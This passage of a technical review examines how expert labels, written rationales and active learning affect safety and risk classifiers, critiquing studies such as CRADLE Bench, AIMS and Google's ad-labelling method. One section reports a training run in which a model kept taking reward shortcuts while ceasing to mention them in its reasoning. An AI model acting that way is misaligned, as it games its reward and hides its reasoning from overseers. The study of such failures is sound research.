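This left 1,121,574 examples, or 58%, which the researchers reduced to 811,897 to balance the categories. The finished classifier has 4 billion parameters and an average F1 of 0.878 on public test sets, compared with 0.858 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues tested several parts of the training method, but none of their comparisons isolates the effect of the filtering.

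The procedure takes little expert time but gives GLM-5.1 great influence over the data. The extra runs can correct random variation in its answers but not consistent errors. If the original annotator and GLM-5.1 make the same mistake, no expert reviews the example. When the experts reject GLM-5.1's change, the procedure drops the example, even though the original label was probably right. The final data therefore contain no examples in which a human label firmly overrides GLM-5.1's answer, although such examples could teach a classifier to avoid GLM-5.1's mistakes.

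### CRADLE Bench

Byun and colleagues used many of these checks in a clinical project, CRADLE Bench, which they released in 2025 and published at a conference in March 2026. It contains 600 test posts and 420 development posts from Reddit. The labels cover suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse, and distinguish current crises from past ones. The annotators were two licensed psychologists, a postdoctoral clinician and a clinical social worker.

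The team labelled in ten rounds. In each of the first three, two experts independently labelled 60 posts, then discussed their disagreements and revised the policy. They added child abuse to the policy after the first round. In the third round, they separated current from past crises and active from passive suicidal thoughts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 6 | 7 | 15 |
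| Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Mean Gwet's AC1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Byun and colleagues considered agreement satisfactory after the third round, partly because AC1 had risen. But kappa had fallen, and for past self-harm it was −0.03 while AC1 was 0.93. Many labels appeared only once or twice in 60 posts, which makes kappa unstable and pushes AC1 up, so the figures do not show that the experts had learned to recognise the same rare crises. For domestic violence, kappa fell from 0.76 to 0.52, and then to 0.41 for current cases and 0.48 for past ones, which might have justified another round of double labelling.

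From the fourth round on, one expert labelled each post. Two more experts joined after training and qualification checks, and the team used difficult cases from earlier rounds as shared training material. Finally, a board-certified psychologist re-examined 131 of the 600 test posts because their labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than humans, labelled the training set. They labelled 4,287 posts, and the researchers discarded the 106 on which all three disagreed. The researchers then fine-tuned each of three models twice, once on the 4,181 posts where at least two of the labelling models agreed and once on the 3,058 where all three did. They scored the fine-tuned models by exact match, the share of test posts for which a model gives exactly the right set of labels.

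| Model | Before fine-tuning | Majority labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 71.7% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 72.8% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 70.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

Byun and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more from label quality and large ones from more data, but they call this a preliminary observation. The evidence is weak because the differences are small: 10 posts out of 600 for the 14-billion-parameter model and two for Llama. In a standard approximate test, the 10-post difference would be statistically significant only if one version of the model was right and the other wrong on at most about 26 posts. Each result also appears to come from a single training run, and repeating a run with the examples in a different random order can shift a score by a similar amount. The 14-billion-parameter model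 trained on majority labels also stopped after two passes through the data, while the others used three.

However, when every category counts equally, the 14-billion-parameter model's average F1 is higher with majority labels (66.3) than with unanimous ones (64.8). This may be because requiring unanimity removes difficult and rare examples. It cut the number of child-abuse labels from 182 to 81, but the number of posts without a crisis only from 1,160 to 1,020. Several runs on each set, plus runs on 3,058 random posts from the majority set, would separate the effect of label quality from that of quantity.

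### The circularity problem

If experts review only the items where a model's answer differs from the annotators' label, every change they make moves the reference labels towards that model's answers. Errors that the model shares with the annotators are not corrected.

Suppose classifiers A and B each sort 1,000 items into two categories with 90% accuracy. The original labels are also 90% correct, and all errors are independent. A reviewer looks only at the 180 items where A disagrees with the original label.

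| Reference labels | Measured accuracy of A | Measured accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| After a perfect review | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| After a review that wrongly accepts A's answer on 18 items | 92.8% | 87.8% |

The perfect review removes 90 of the 100 label errors, but it still makes A look better than B when they are equally good. In the last row, the reviewer sides with A on a fifth of the 90 items where the label was right and A was wrong, and the false difference grows to five points.

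CRADLE Bench may contain a difference of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 493 of the 600 final labels (82.2%). If the team scored the same model answers it used for flagging, Claude matched at most 469 of the original labels (78.2%), and the psychologist must have changed at least 24 labels to Claude's answer. Those changes may all be right, but Gemini's answers played no part in the flagging, and some of its lower score (78.2% on the posts it did not refuse) could come from the choice of posts to review. In Nahum and colleagues' study, GPT-4 helped to select the labels for review, and its AUROC then rose from 0.81 to 0.93. GPT-4o took no part in the selection and rose from 0.81 to 0.91, so much of the improvement probably comes from correcting real label errors or from mistakes common to such models.

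Medical researchers had the same problem when they compared a new laboratory test with an imperfect older one and retested only the samples on which the two disagreed. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) calls this selective retesting discrepant resolution. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that it usually makes the new test look better than it is. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example of the practice and its problems.

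Hiding a model's answer until reviewers have made their first judgments, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did, reduces the pressure to agree with it. But this doesn't catch errors in items that nobody reviews. For example, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepted 20,133 safety labels because three models agreed on them, and sent annotators only the conversations on which the models disagreed.

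To measure the remaining errors, a team can add a random sample of undisputed items to the review. Reviewers should see them mixed with the disputed ones, without the original labels or the models' answers. The overall error rate is then:

error rate = (share disputed × error rate among disputed items) + (share undisputed × error rate in the random sample)

In *ReviewMap* (2026), a study of comments in peer reviews, five people labelled all 470 comments, and the labels from a panel of language models differed from the human reference on 47. The models disagreed with one another on 69 comments, which included 30 of these mismatches. The other 17 were among the 401 comments on which the models were unanimous. Reviewing only the comments on which the models disagreed would therefore have missed 36% of the mismatches.

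The undisputed group in CRADLE Bench has 469 posts. Suppose experts relabelled a random sample of 150 and found three errors, or 2%. They would estimate about 9 errors in the whole group, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 27. If there were 27 errors, a model that had repeated all of them would have an exact match score 4.5 points too high, which is more than the difference between Gemini and Claude.

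## Training on experts' reasons and corrected model reasoning

A checked label gives the right category but not the reason for it. A psychologist who changes the label of the message about the dog from "safe" to "at risk" has recognised a possible plan, but a classifier that receives only the label has to infer this from similar messages, which are rare. Experts can supply the reason by writing a rationale or correcting a model's. These corrections may change the classifier's decisions or only its explanations, and many studies measure just one of the two.

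### Written, edited and rejected reasons

Suppose the invented chatbot's classifier produces this output for the message: "The user has found a home for the dog, which is good news. Safe." A psychologist can respond in three ways.

| Expert's action | Result | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new reason | "Arranges care for a pet and sets a date, which suggests a plan. At risk." | The expert's own argument |
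| Edit the model's reason | "The user has found a home for the dog and sets a date, which suggests a plan. At risk." | A correct argument and the place where the model went wrong |
| Reject the model's reason | A mark meaning "wrong" | Evidence against this one answer |

An expert can reject a model's output in seconds, but the rejection doesn't show whether they objected to the label, the reason or both. Editing gives more information, but an expert who starts from a model's text may leave in claims they wouldn't have written.

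Experts can also judge reasoning step by step. In 2023, OpenAI had people mark each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as right, wrong or neutral, and used the marks to train a second model that scored new solutions. Mathematics suits this method because people can usually agree on whether a step is valid, whereas two psychologists may accept different reasons for the same label.

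Annotators can also explain a label by marking the words that led them to it. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained a classifier to give more weight to such words. The words the model weighted most tended not to match the marked words before this training, but tended to match them afterwards. However, the classifier scored lower than ordinary classifiers on one measure of fairness between groups, and the marked data cost more to collect than labels alone.

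### How a reason enters training

The simplest method treats the reason as text to imitate. The training text for a message x is the reason followed by the label, and the loss is a sum over its words w:

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The label is one word among many in the summed loss. The statements of user intent that Ferrao and colleagues collected have a median length of 11 words. If a model gives each of 11 words a probability of 0.5, those words add 7.6 to the loss. A label with a probability of 0.15 adds 1.9, a fifth of the total. The rest of the loss trains the model to reproduce the annotator's wording, and a longer rationale would shrink the label's share further.

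An edited reason is well suited to direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the expert's version as the preferred text and the model's draft as the rejected one. The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β [ log(p(c⁺) / p₀(c⁺)) − log(p(c⁻) / p₀(c⁻)) ] )

Here c⁺ is the preferred text and c⁻ is the rejected one, each including its label. The model in training assigns a text the probability p, and a frozen copy from before DPO assigns it p₀. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is always between 0 and 1. The larger β is, the less the model has to depart from the frozen copy to lower the loss.

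At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose training makes the psychologist's version four times as likely as before and the draft a quarter as likely. With β = 0.3, the input to σ is 0.3 × (log 4 + log 4) = 0.83, and the loss falls to 0.36.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two texts change relative to each other. It would also be 0.36 if the psychologist's version became half as likely and the draft 32 times less likely, so DPO can make a model less likely to write the text the expert preferred. The shared opening, "The user has found a home for the dog", has no effect because its probabilities cancel out, so the training signal begins where the psychologist changed the text.

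When an expert rejects a model's reason, they don't supply a better one. A team can pair the rejected reason with another answer that the expert accepted, or turn the expert's judgment into a reward. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same message, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The next table applies two scoring rules from Ferrao and colleagues' study to four possible answers about the dog. One rule scores only the label, while the other multiplies that score by 1, 0.5 or 0.1 for a good, decent or bad reason.

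| Answer | Label reward | Label × reason reward |
|---|---|---|
| At risk, because of the pet and the date | 1 | 1 |
| At risk, because of the date | 1 | 0.5 |
| At risk, because it mentions an animal | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.4 |

The absurd reason about animals has an above-average label reward, so training on that reward makes it more likely. Training on the combined reward makes it less likely, even though its label is right, because its combined reward is below average.

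### Experts rarely correct a classifier's reasoning

No published study appears to have trained a risk classifier on model reasoning that experts had edited. In the closest work, people or other models judge the reasoning without rewriting it.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, used a language model instead of an expert to judge rationales. They trained small models to recognise depression in Reddit posts by imitating larger models' rationales. For each depression post, a large model wrote ten rationales. GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 10 by how well they connected the post to the symptoms in the DSM-5, the manual psychiatrists use for diagnosis. The researchers kept the highest-scoring one.

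Selecting rationales raised F1 in 25 of 27 combinations of large model, small model and prompt. For example, when GPT-4o wrote the rationales with a standard prompt, a Llama 2 model's F1 rose from 81.3 to 85.7. Part of the gain may come from better labels, because the training text also includes the large model's verdict, and a rationale that lists more symptoms is more likely to end with "depressed". The posts came from forums about mental disorders and from random forums, so a correct answer is not a diagnosis. The study suggests that expert selection of rationales is worth testing, but it does not show whether a psychiatrist would choose the same ones as GPT-4o.

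*SMARTER* (2025) trained toxicity classifiers by imitation and then DPO, and had annotators compare two models' explanations of the same correct label. The annotators had no significant preference between the models' explanations of hateful or offensive posts, but strongly preferred Llama's explanations of normal ones. The researchers then trained each model on the other's output, so people never corrected individual explanations.

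### AIMS: stated intents for hard prompts

The fullest test of human-written reasons is AIMS, a June 2026 dataset by Ferrao and colleagues. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix, a public collection of safe and harmful prompts. They then selected prompts from the rest to which the classifiers gave an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these prompts were adversarial, meaning they used devices such as role play to get around safety rules. After quality filtering, AIMS contains 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

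Six university students wrote the intents. They had bachelor's degrees and some coursework in language processing, and they practised on 30 shared prompts, but they were not experts in any of the dangers involved. The median annotation took 57 seconds. Their instructions were to state what the user wanted and leave out any framing that disguised it. In one prompt, the user asked the model to imagine being a chemistry professor and describe a "safe and legal" substance with properties like those of ricin. The annotator wrote that the user wanted a lecture about a fictional substance similar to ricin, and labelled the prompt harmful.

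The students' labels differed from the WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of prompts. On 15.2% of prompts, the students' label was "harmful" and the WildGuardMix label was "safe", and on 12.3% it was the reverse. These differences cannot all be errors in WildGuardMix, because the students also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.55 for safe versus harmful. If about half the labels were "harmful", that kappa would mean that two students disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, nearly as often as their labels differed from WildGuardMix.

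Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers on AIMS in several ways and measured average F1 on five public test sets.

| Comparison | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Students' labels replace WildGuardMix labels | 0.800 | 0.811 |
| Students' intents added to their labels | 0.811 | 0.822 |
| DPO after imitation, average of ten runs | 0.792 | 0.795 |
| DPO after imitation, selected run | 0.792 | 0.812 |
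| Reward for faithful intents added to reward for correct labels | 0.818 | 0.836 |

For the first two rows, the language model GPT-OSS-120B received the correct label and wrote reasoning to support it, and a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, learned to imitate the result. New labels and added intents each raised F1 by 0.011, which is about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of test examples (roughly ±0.012 for the reward-trained models). The researchers also chose this pair of models because it did best on validation data when trained with human intents, so the comparison favours the intents.

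Training with an intent beat training with reasoning alone in nine of the 12 pairs of large and small models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three conditions included an intent, one from students and one from models, and one of them would come first in about eight pairs by chance. The students' intents came first in six pairs, compared with the four expected by chance.

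### Preference training and rewards in AIMS

For DPO, the preferred text was always a student's intent and label. To find texts to reject, Ferrao and colleagues had the imitation-trained model suggest ten intents for each prompt, then asked it which label followed from each. One version of the training rejected intents that led to the wrong label. The other rejected intents that led to the right label but that a language model judged to misstate the user's goal.

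The researchers repeated this ten times with new suggestions and reported the run that scored highest on separate validation data. In the version that rejected wrong labels, the selected run reached 0.812, but the ten runs averaged 0.795 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The average gain over imitation was 0.003, about one standard error. The version that rejected unfaithful intents averaged 0.786, slightly below imitation alone. Choosing a run on validation data is legitimate, and a company could do the same, but a fair comparison would also select the best of ten imitation runs.

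The reward experiment showed the largest gain. Both versions asked the model to reason and state an intent, so the comparison isolates the effect of rewarding a good intent, although the fuller reward also penalised intents of unusual length. F1 rose from 0.818 (95% interval 0.807 to 0.830) to 0.836 (0.824 to 0.847). Performance improved by 5.4 points on XSTest, which checks for false alarms on harmless prompts, and by 5.8 on ToxicChat, but fell by 2.5 on AEGIS 2.0.

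These intervals account for the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. When the researchers started the same reward training from the imitation-trained model instead, F1 was 0.826. The judge was also unreliable. Its decisions on whether to reject each of 100 intents matched a domain expert's 74% of the time and a second person's 66% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. Rewards based on an expert's judgments might work better, but a single training run can require thousands of judgments.

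AIMS moderately supports the claim that people's reasons can improve decisions, since F1 depends only on the labels the classifier outputs. It provides little evidence about clinical experts, whose reasons may contain more information that a model hasn't already learned.

### LeanGuard: the same model with and without reasoning

However, training the model to write out its reasoning did not improve F1 in Na's June 2026 experiments with the classifier LeanGuard. The training examples included model-written reasoning as well as labels. Na trained one version of a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters to write the reasoning before its verdict, and another to give only the verdict. Over three runs each, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. For a small T5 model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97.

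Na argues that this happens because the model reaches its verdict first and then writes reasoning to justify it. When Na had a trained model write its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. A simple test of the model's internal state predicted "harmful" with the same confidence, 0.67, near the beginning of the reasoning and at the verdict.

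The evidence suggests that the reasoning is useless, but a stable verdict does not prove it. A model that produces the same sound argument every time will give a stable verdict even if the verdict depends on that argument. A stronger test would replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and check whether the model's verdict changes to match.

Na also argues that reasoning cannot correct the effects of wrong labels, because a model that has learned a wrong verdict will produce reasoning that supports it. This is plausible for reasoning produced to fit a given label, but untested, because Na added noise only when training label-only models.

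In the mathematical part of the argument, Na says that a classifier's reasoning cannot add information about the person who wrote the message, because the reasoning comes entirely from the message and the model. It can only make existing information easier to use. But during training, an expert's rationale can add knowledge that neither the message nor the model supplies, such as the clinical meaning of giving away a pet.

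That difference may explain why AIMS and LeanGuard disagree. In a preliminary comparison on validation data, Ferrao and colleagues' Llama model scored 0.631 with no training, 0.668 after training on labels alone and 0.750 after imitating both intents and labels. Labels for about a thousand hard prompts had improved the model only a little, so the intents could still improve it further. Na's models had over a hundred times as many labels, and the reasoning they were trained on came from another model. Harder test questions are a less likely explanation, because the two studies share several public test sets.

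Reasoning can also make it harder to set a threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, LeanGuard's small label-only classifier found 44.8% of harmful items, while a reasoning classifier found only 10.1%. If 100 of 10,000 messages came from people at risk, the label-only classifier would find about 45 of them and the reasoning classifier about 10, and each classifier would raise 99 false alarms. Once a model has written that a message is harmful, it gives the word "harmful" a probability close to 1, so its scores hardly distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also reports that reasoning improves accuracy in safety detection but can hurt recall at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice.

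### ThinkGuard: the explanation comes after the verdict

A reason can affect decisions even if the classifier never reads it before deciding. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model write critiques that explained the human labels in BeaverTails. They then trained Llama Guard 3 to output a label first and a critique second, using the sum of two losses:

L = −log p(label | x) − Σ log p(critique wordₜ | x, label, earlier words)

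A user who needs only the label can stop the model before it generates the critique. Because the label comes first, the critique cannot influence it, so any improvement in decisions must come from what the model learned during training.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3 | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.5 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 43.4 | 56.0 | 63.5 |
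| OpenAI Moderation | 77.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 72.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Average F1 | 64.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 |

Labels account for 7.9 points of the average improvement over Llama Guard 3, and critiques for 2.5. The critiques slightly lowered the score on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, but raised it on two datasets the model had not trained on. They may have kept the model from overfitting to the habits of BeaverTails' annotators.

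The models that wrote the critiques had to justify whatever label they were given. The *CourtGuard* audit changed nearly 15% of BeaverTails labels, so ThinkGuard may have learned from a fair number of persuasive arguments for wrong labels. An expert who writes a reason before choosing a label may notice such an error. In AIMS, the students worked from the prompt alone, without seeing the original label.

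### When rationales help

The benefit of rationales depends heavily on the task. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained Llama 2 on 18 tasks, with and without rationales from GPT-3.5. They kept only rationales that led to the correct answer. Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including some in which the model only had to classify a text.

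Rationales helped more on harder tasks. The researchers fitted a line that predicts how much rationales help, based on the accuracy of a model trained on labels alone. The printed equation has a plus sign where the trend they describe requires a minus. With the sign corrected, the line predicts that rationales stop helping once label-only accuracy passes about 84%. That figure does not transfer directly to risk classifiers, because none of the tasks concerned safety and accuracy is a poor measure when risk is rare. The pattern still suggests having experts write rationales for difficult messages, such as indirect hints, and provide only labels for obvious ones.

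Rationales also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on 12 of the 18 tasks. LeanGuard's verdicts were overconfident, perhaps because that study measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed. Na used the probability of the verdict after a single piece of reasoning. Sampling several answers could therefore give a reasoning classifier more useful scores, but it would take several times as much compute.

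### Changing the explanation without changing the decision

Training can improve a model's explanations even when its answers stay wrong. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), clinicians scored a small model's explanations before and after training. Where training corrected a wrong answer, the average score for clinical accuracy and completeness rose by 2.18. Where the answer stayed wrong, that score still rose by 0.42, and the scores for clarity and for organisation also rose. A clinician who reads only the explanation could therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

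Reward training can also change the connection between a model's explanation and its decision while leaving the explanation nearly as it was. Ferrao and colleagues describe a user who asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The imitation-trained and reward-trained models described the intent in almost the same words, but the first labelled the question harmful and the second correctly labelled it safe. The two models described the intent very similarly but gave opposite labels in six of the 71 ToxicChat false alarms that reward training corrected.

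Checking explanations is still useful for the people who review a classifier's flags. *ReasoningShield* (2025) presents a classifier for detecting danger in other models' reasoning. Annotators found that its explanations pointed to real evidence in 89.2% of 120 risky cases, compared with 54.2% for the general-purpose Llama-3.2-3B. In 80 safe cases, its explanations never cited harmless content as dangerous, while Llama's did in 35. An explanation that points to real evidence helps a reviewer find the relevant passage quickly, but it doesn't establish that the passage caused the verdict.

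Penalising bad reasons may also teach a model to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run. The model, which was not a risk classifier, sometimes took shortcuts, meaning that it earned a high score without doing the task as intended. The training penalised shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. By the end, the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

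If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

A risk classifier could learn to hide its reasons in the same way. Suppose it flags "I was suicidal in my twenties, and therapy got me through it" and gives the word "suicidal" as its reason. If psychologists keep rejecting that explanation, DPO or a penalty can teach the model to write a more clinical one while still flagging the message because of that word. Preference pairs can influence the decision somewhat if the preferred text also has a different label, but may not affect it at all if only the reason differs.

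A team can test for this by changing the message instead of the reasoning. If the corrected classifier's explanation gives the date as the reason for flagging the message about the dog, removing "after Friday" should lower the probability it assigns to "at risk". If the probability stays the same across many such edits, the date was probably not the reason for the flag, even if the explanation closely matches what a psychologist would write.

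## Choosing which items experts label and retraining in rounds

Experts need time to provide labels, reasons and corrections, and with random sampling they spend nearly all of it on safe messages. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 random messages contain about ten risky ones. If 12 in 100 risky messages are indirect hints, as in the earlier example, only about one of those ten is a hint like the message about finding a home for the dog.

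In active learning, the team uses the current model to choose which items people label next. It then adds the new labels, retrains the model and repeats until the budget runs out. A common version, uncertainty sampling, picks the items whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. AIMS chose its hard prompts in much the same way. Before training, the model in the first section gave "I was suicidal in my twenties" a probability of 0.60, "I'm drowning in work" 0.70 and the message about the dog 0.15. Uncertainty sampling would therefore send the experts the message about the dog last, although it is the only risky one.

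### Google's method for unsafe advertisements

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a form of active learning that Google uses to train models to detect unsafe ads. Its example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads in production traffic.

1. A language model that has not been fine-tuned reads a description of clickbait and labels a large set of ads. It misses many clickbait ads at this stage.
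2. A program sorts the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ads, then does the same for the ads labelled "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two categories.
3. Within each overlap, the program finds the pairs of ads that are most alike but have opposite labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, pairs that cover more of the range of ads come first.
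5. The team splits the experts' labels at random into one set for fine-tuning and one for evaluation.
6. The team fine-tunes the model and starts the next round. It stops when the kappa between model and experts matches the kappa among the experts, or when it no longer improves.

For the invented support chatbot, a pair might be "I've found a home for the dog, so nobody will have to worry after Friday" and "I've found a home for the dog, so we can travel after Friday". If the model labels one "at risk" and the other "safe", a psychologist labels the pair and the model learns from those labels which difference matters. If the model labels both messages and every similar message "safe", neither is sent to the psychologist.

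The first half of the stopping rule could end training too early, because a model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other. This made no difference in Google's experiment, where every model's agreement with the experts levelled off below the experts' agreement with each other.

### A few hundred expert labels against 100,000 from the crowd

Krause and Chang tested the method on two tasks with two small Gemini models. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on crowd workers' labels.

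| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Expert labels for fine-tuning | about 400 | about 250 |
| Expert labels for evaluation | about 250 | about 150 |
| Rounds | 6 | 5 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa between crowd and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model: crowd labels / expert labels | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
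| 3.25-billion-parameter model: crowd labels / expert labels | 0.36 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.38 |

The last two rows show the kappa between the model and the experts. The larger model's kappa rose by 0.20 and 0.15, or 55% to 65%. The smaller model hardly improved, though it did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. The fine-tuning sets were about 250 and 400 times smaller, which is less than the three orders of magnitude Krause and Chang claim. The factor of 10,000 in their title comes from larger production models, for which they publish no scores.

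The gain on the harder task is also uncertain. A kappa measured on 150 items, 40% of them risky, has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.15, which is as large as the gain. Testing both models on the same items would make the comparison more precise, but the post gives no intervals.

### Three changes at once

The expert and crowd training sets differed in who labelled the items, how the team selected them and what share were risky. About 5% of the crowd labels were positive, compared with about 40% in the expert sets. The experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed.

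Class balance alone could produce a sizeable difference in kappa. Suppose risky ads look the same in the training and test sets, and so do safe ads. A model trained on data with 5% risky ads then gives a score of only 0.07 to an ad that has a 50% chance of being risky in a test set with 40% risky ads. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags only ads whose chance of being risky is above 93%. It would miss many risky ads and get a low kappa even if it ranked the ads as well as the other model. Lowering the threshold would not require retraining and might recover part of the gain, but Krause and Chang do not say whether they tried it.

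The evaluation items also came from the same selection process as the experts' training items. The expert-trained models had therefore learned from the kind of ad used in the test, while the crowd-trained models had learned mostly from ordinary ads.

Google could have separated some of these effects with labels it already had. It had crowd labels for the expert-labelled items, which it used to calculate the kappas of 0.59 and 0.41. Fine-tuning on the same 400 ads with the crowd's labels would have shown the effect of using experts instead of the crowd. Fine-tuning on 400 ads drawn from the crowd's set, 40% of them positive, would have tested whether the careful selection of pairs was necessary. The experiment supports the combined method for the larger model, but it doesn't show which part to choose if a team can afford only the experts or only the selection method.

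### Whether label quality must exceed 0.8

Krause and Chang write that, in Google's experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the kappa between experts is above 0.8. Yet the larger model still improved on their harder task, where kappa was 0.78. This may be consistent with their claim if other projects below 0.8 failed, since they say only that expert labels aren't reliably better there. But the post describes no such failures and no experiment that varied label quality, so its only support for the cut-off is Google's reported experience.

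The two kappas, 0.81 and 0.78, are also very close. If each expert flags 40% of the items, they correspond to raw agreement of 91% and 89%. Because kappa depends on the base rate, a cut-off chosen on sets where 40% of the items are risky does not transfer to random traffic.

In the post, Google promised a follow-up on how to reach this quality consistently, but it did not appear to have published one by early December 2026. *Building better AI benchmarks*, by two other Google researchers (Korn and Welty, 2026), addresses the related question of whether to spend a budget for test labels on more items or on more raters per item.

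### Errors that the model is sure about

Uncertainty sampling works only if the model is uncertain about the items it gets wrong. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) compared eight selection rules with random sampling on data where about 1% of texts belonged to the rare category. Each run started with 100 labelled texts, half of them from the rare category, and added 100 more in each of ten rounds. Uncertainty sampling raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.69 on news articles but lowered it from 0.13 to 0.05 on hate speech against religious groups.

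The researchers then limited the hateful examples in the starting set to those about Muslims and measured how much hate speech against other religions the final classifier found. Teams that collect their first examples by keyword search face a similar problem, because the search finds only the kinds of risk in which the keywords appear.

| Selection rule | Recall, hate speech against Muslims | Recall, other religions |
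|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 10% | 2% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

The first classifier labelled hate speech against other religions as harmless with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling rarely selected it and later classifiers made the same mistake. Discriminative active learning trains a second model to distinguish labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then picks the texts least like those already labelled. It found 101 hateful comments in ten rounds, 94 of them about the missing religions. It did worse on the news articles, where its F1 of 0.58 was well below that of uncertainty sampling. No selection rule reached a precision of 0.2 on hate speech.

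Google's method may have the same weakness, since experts never see a dangerous ad that sits in the middle of a benign cluster with no flagged ad near it. The evaluation set comes from the same pairs, so it cannot be used to find the gap. If a support chatbot's first model recognises only explicit threats, the model could go through six rounds of expert review, improve its kappa each time and still miss messages like the one about the dog.

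Active learning may not be worth the effort when risky items are common. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) first used a language model to filter 277,902 German TikTok comments down to 25,974 about immigration, roughly 22% of them hostile to immigrants. None of the four active learning rules they then tested reliably beat random sampling, because the filter had already removed most of the irrelevant comments.

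Their study also shows that a classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to which decisions need later review. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.90, and those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of theirs above that level. A team that sends reviewers only low-confidence decisions would miss these errors.

### Mining for borderline examples

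A team can also search for items that resemble known risky ones. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for Google that detects ads that are offensive only when paired with a particular search query. For example, an ad for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless by itself but inappropriate when someone searches for a graduation dress for an eight-year-old.

The researchers started from ads that people had labelled offensive. They linked ads in a network, with stronger links between ads that had similar images and landing pages, and used label propagation to spread the "offensive" label along the links. The standard version of this algorithm repeatedly sets each unlabelled ad's score to the average of its neighbours' scores, weighted by link strength. An ad with a link of strength 0.9 to an offensive ad (score 1) and a link of strength 0.3 to a harmless ad (score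 0) gets a score of (0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

The researchers added ads above a threshold to the original offensive ads and used this larger group to find borderline pairs of queries and ads for labelling. They drew pairs from ads that users had seen and from ads that existing filters had rejected. Without the rejected ads, the classifier would have had no examples of the offensive ads that the filters already caught.

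People labelled several thousand of these pairs to train a large "teacher" model, which then labelled millions more to train the small model that Google deployed. In a live test, the small model reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with an older classifier, at the same false-alarm rate. The new system also had a different design and far more training data, and Kumar and colleagues report no results for a version without the mining, so it is unknown how much the mining contributed to the improvement.

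Links based on images can find an offensive ad with new wording, which a model that relies on text might pass with high confidence. But an offensive ad unlike any known one has no strong link to the starting group. Kumar and colleagues also had experts review likely labelling mistakes, including items labelled "offensive" that an early model classified as harmless with high confidence. This review corrects existing labels but does not find confident errors among unlabelled ads.

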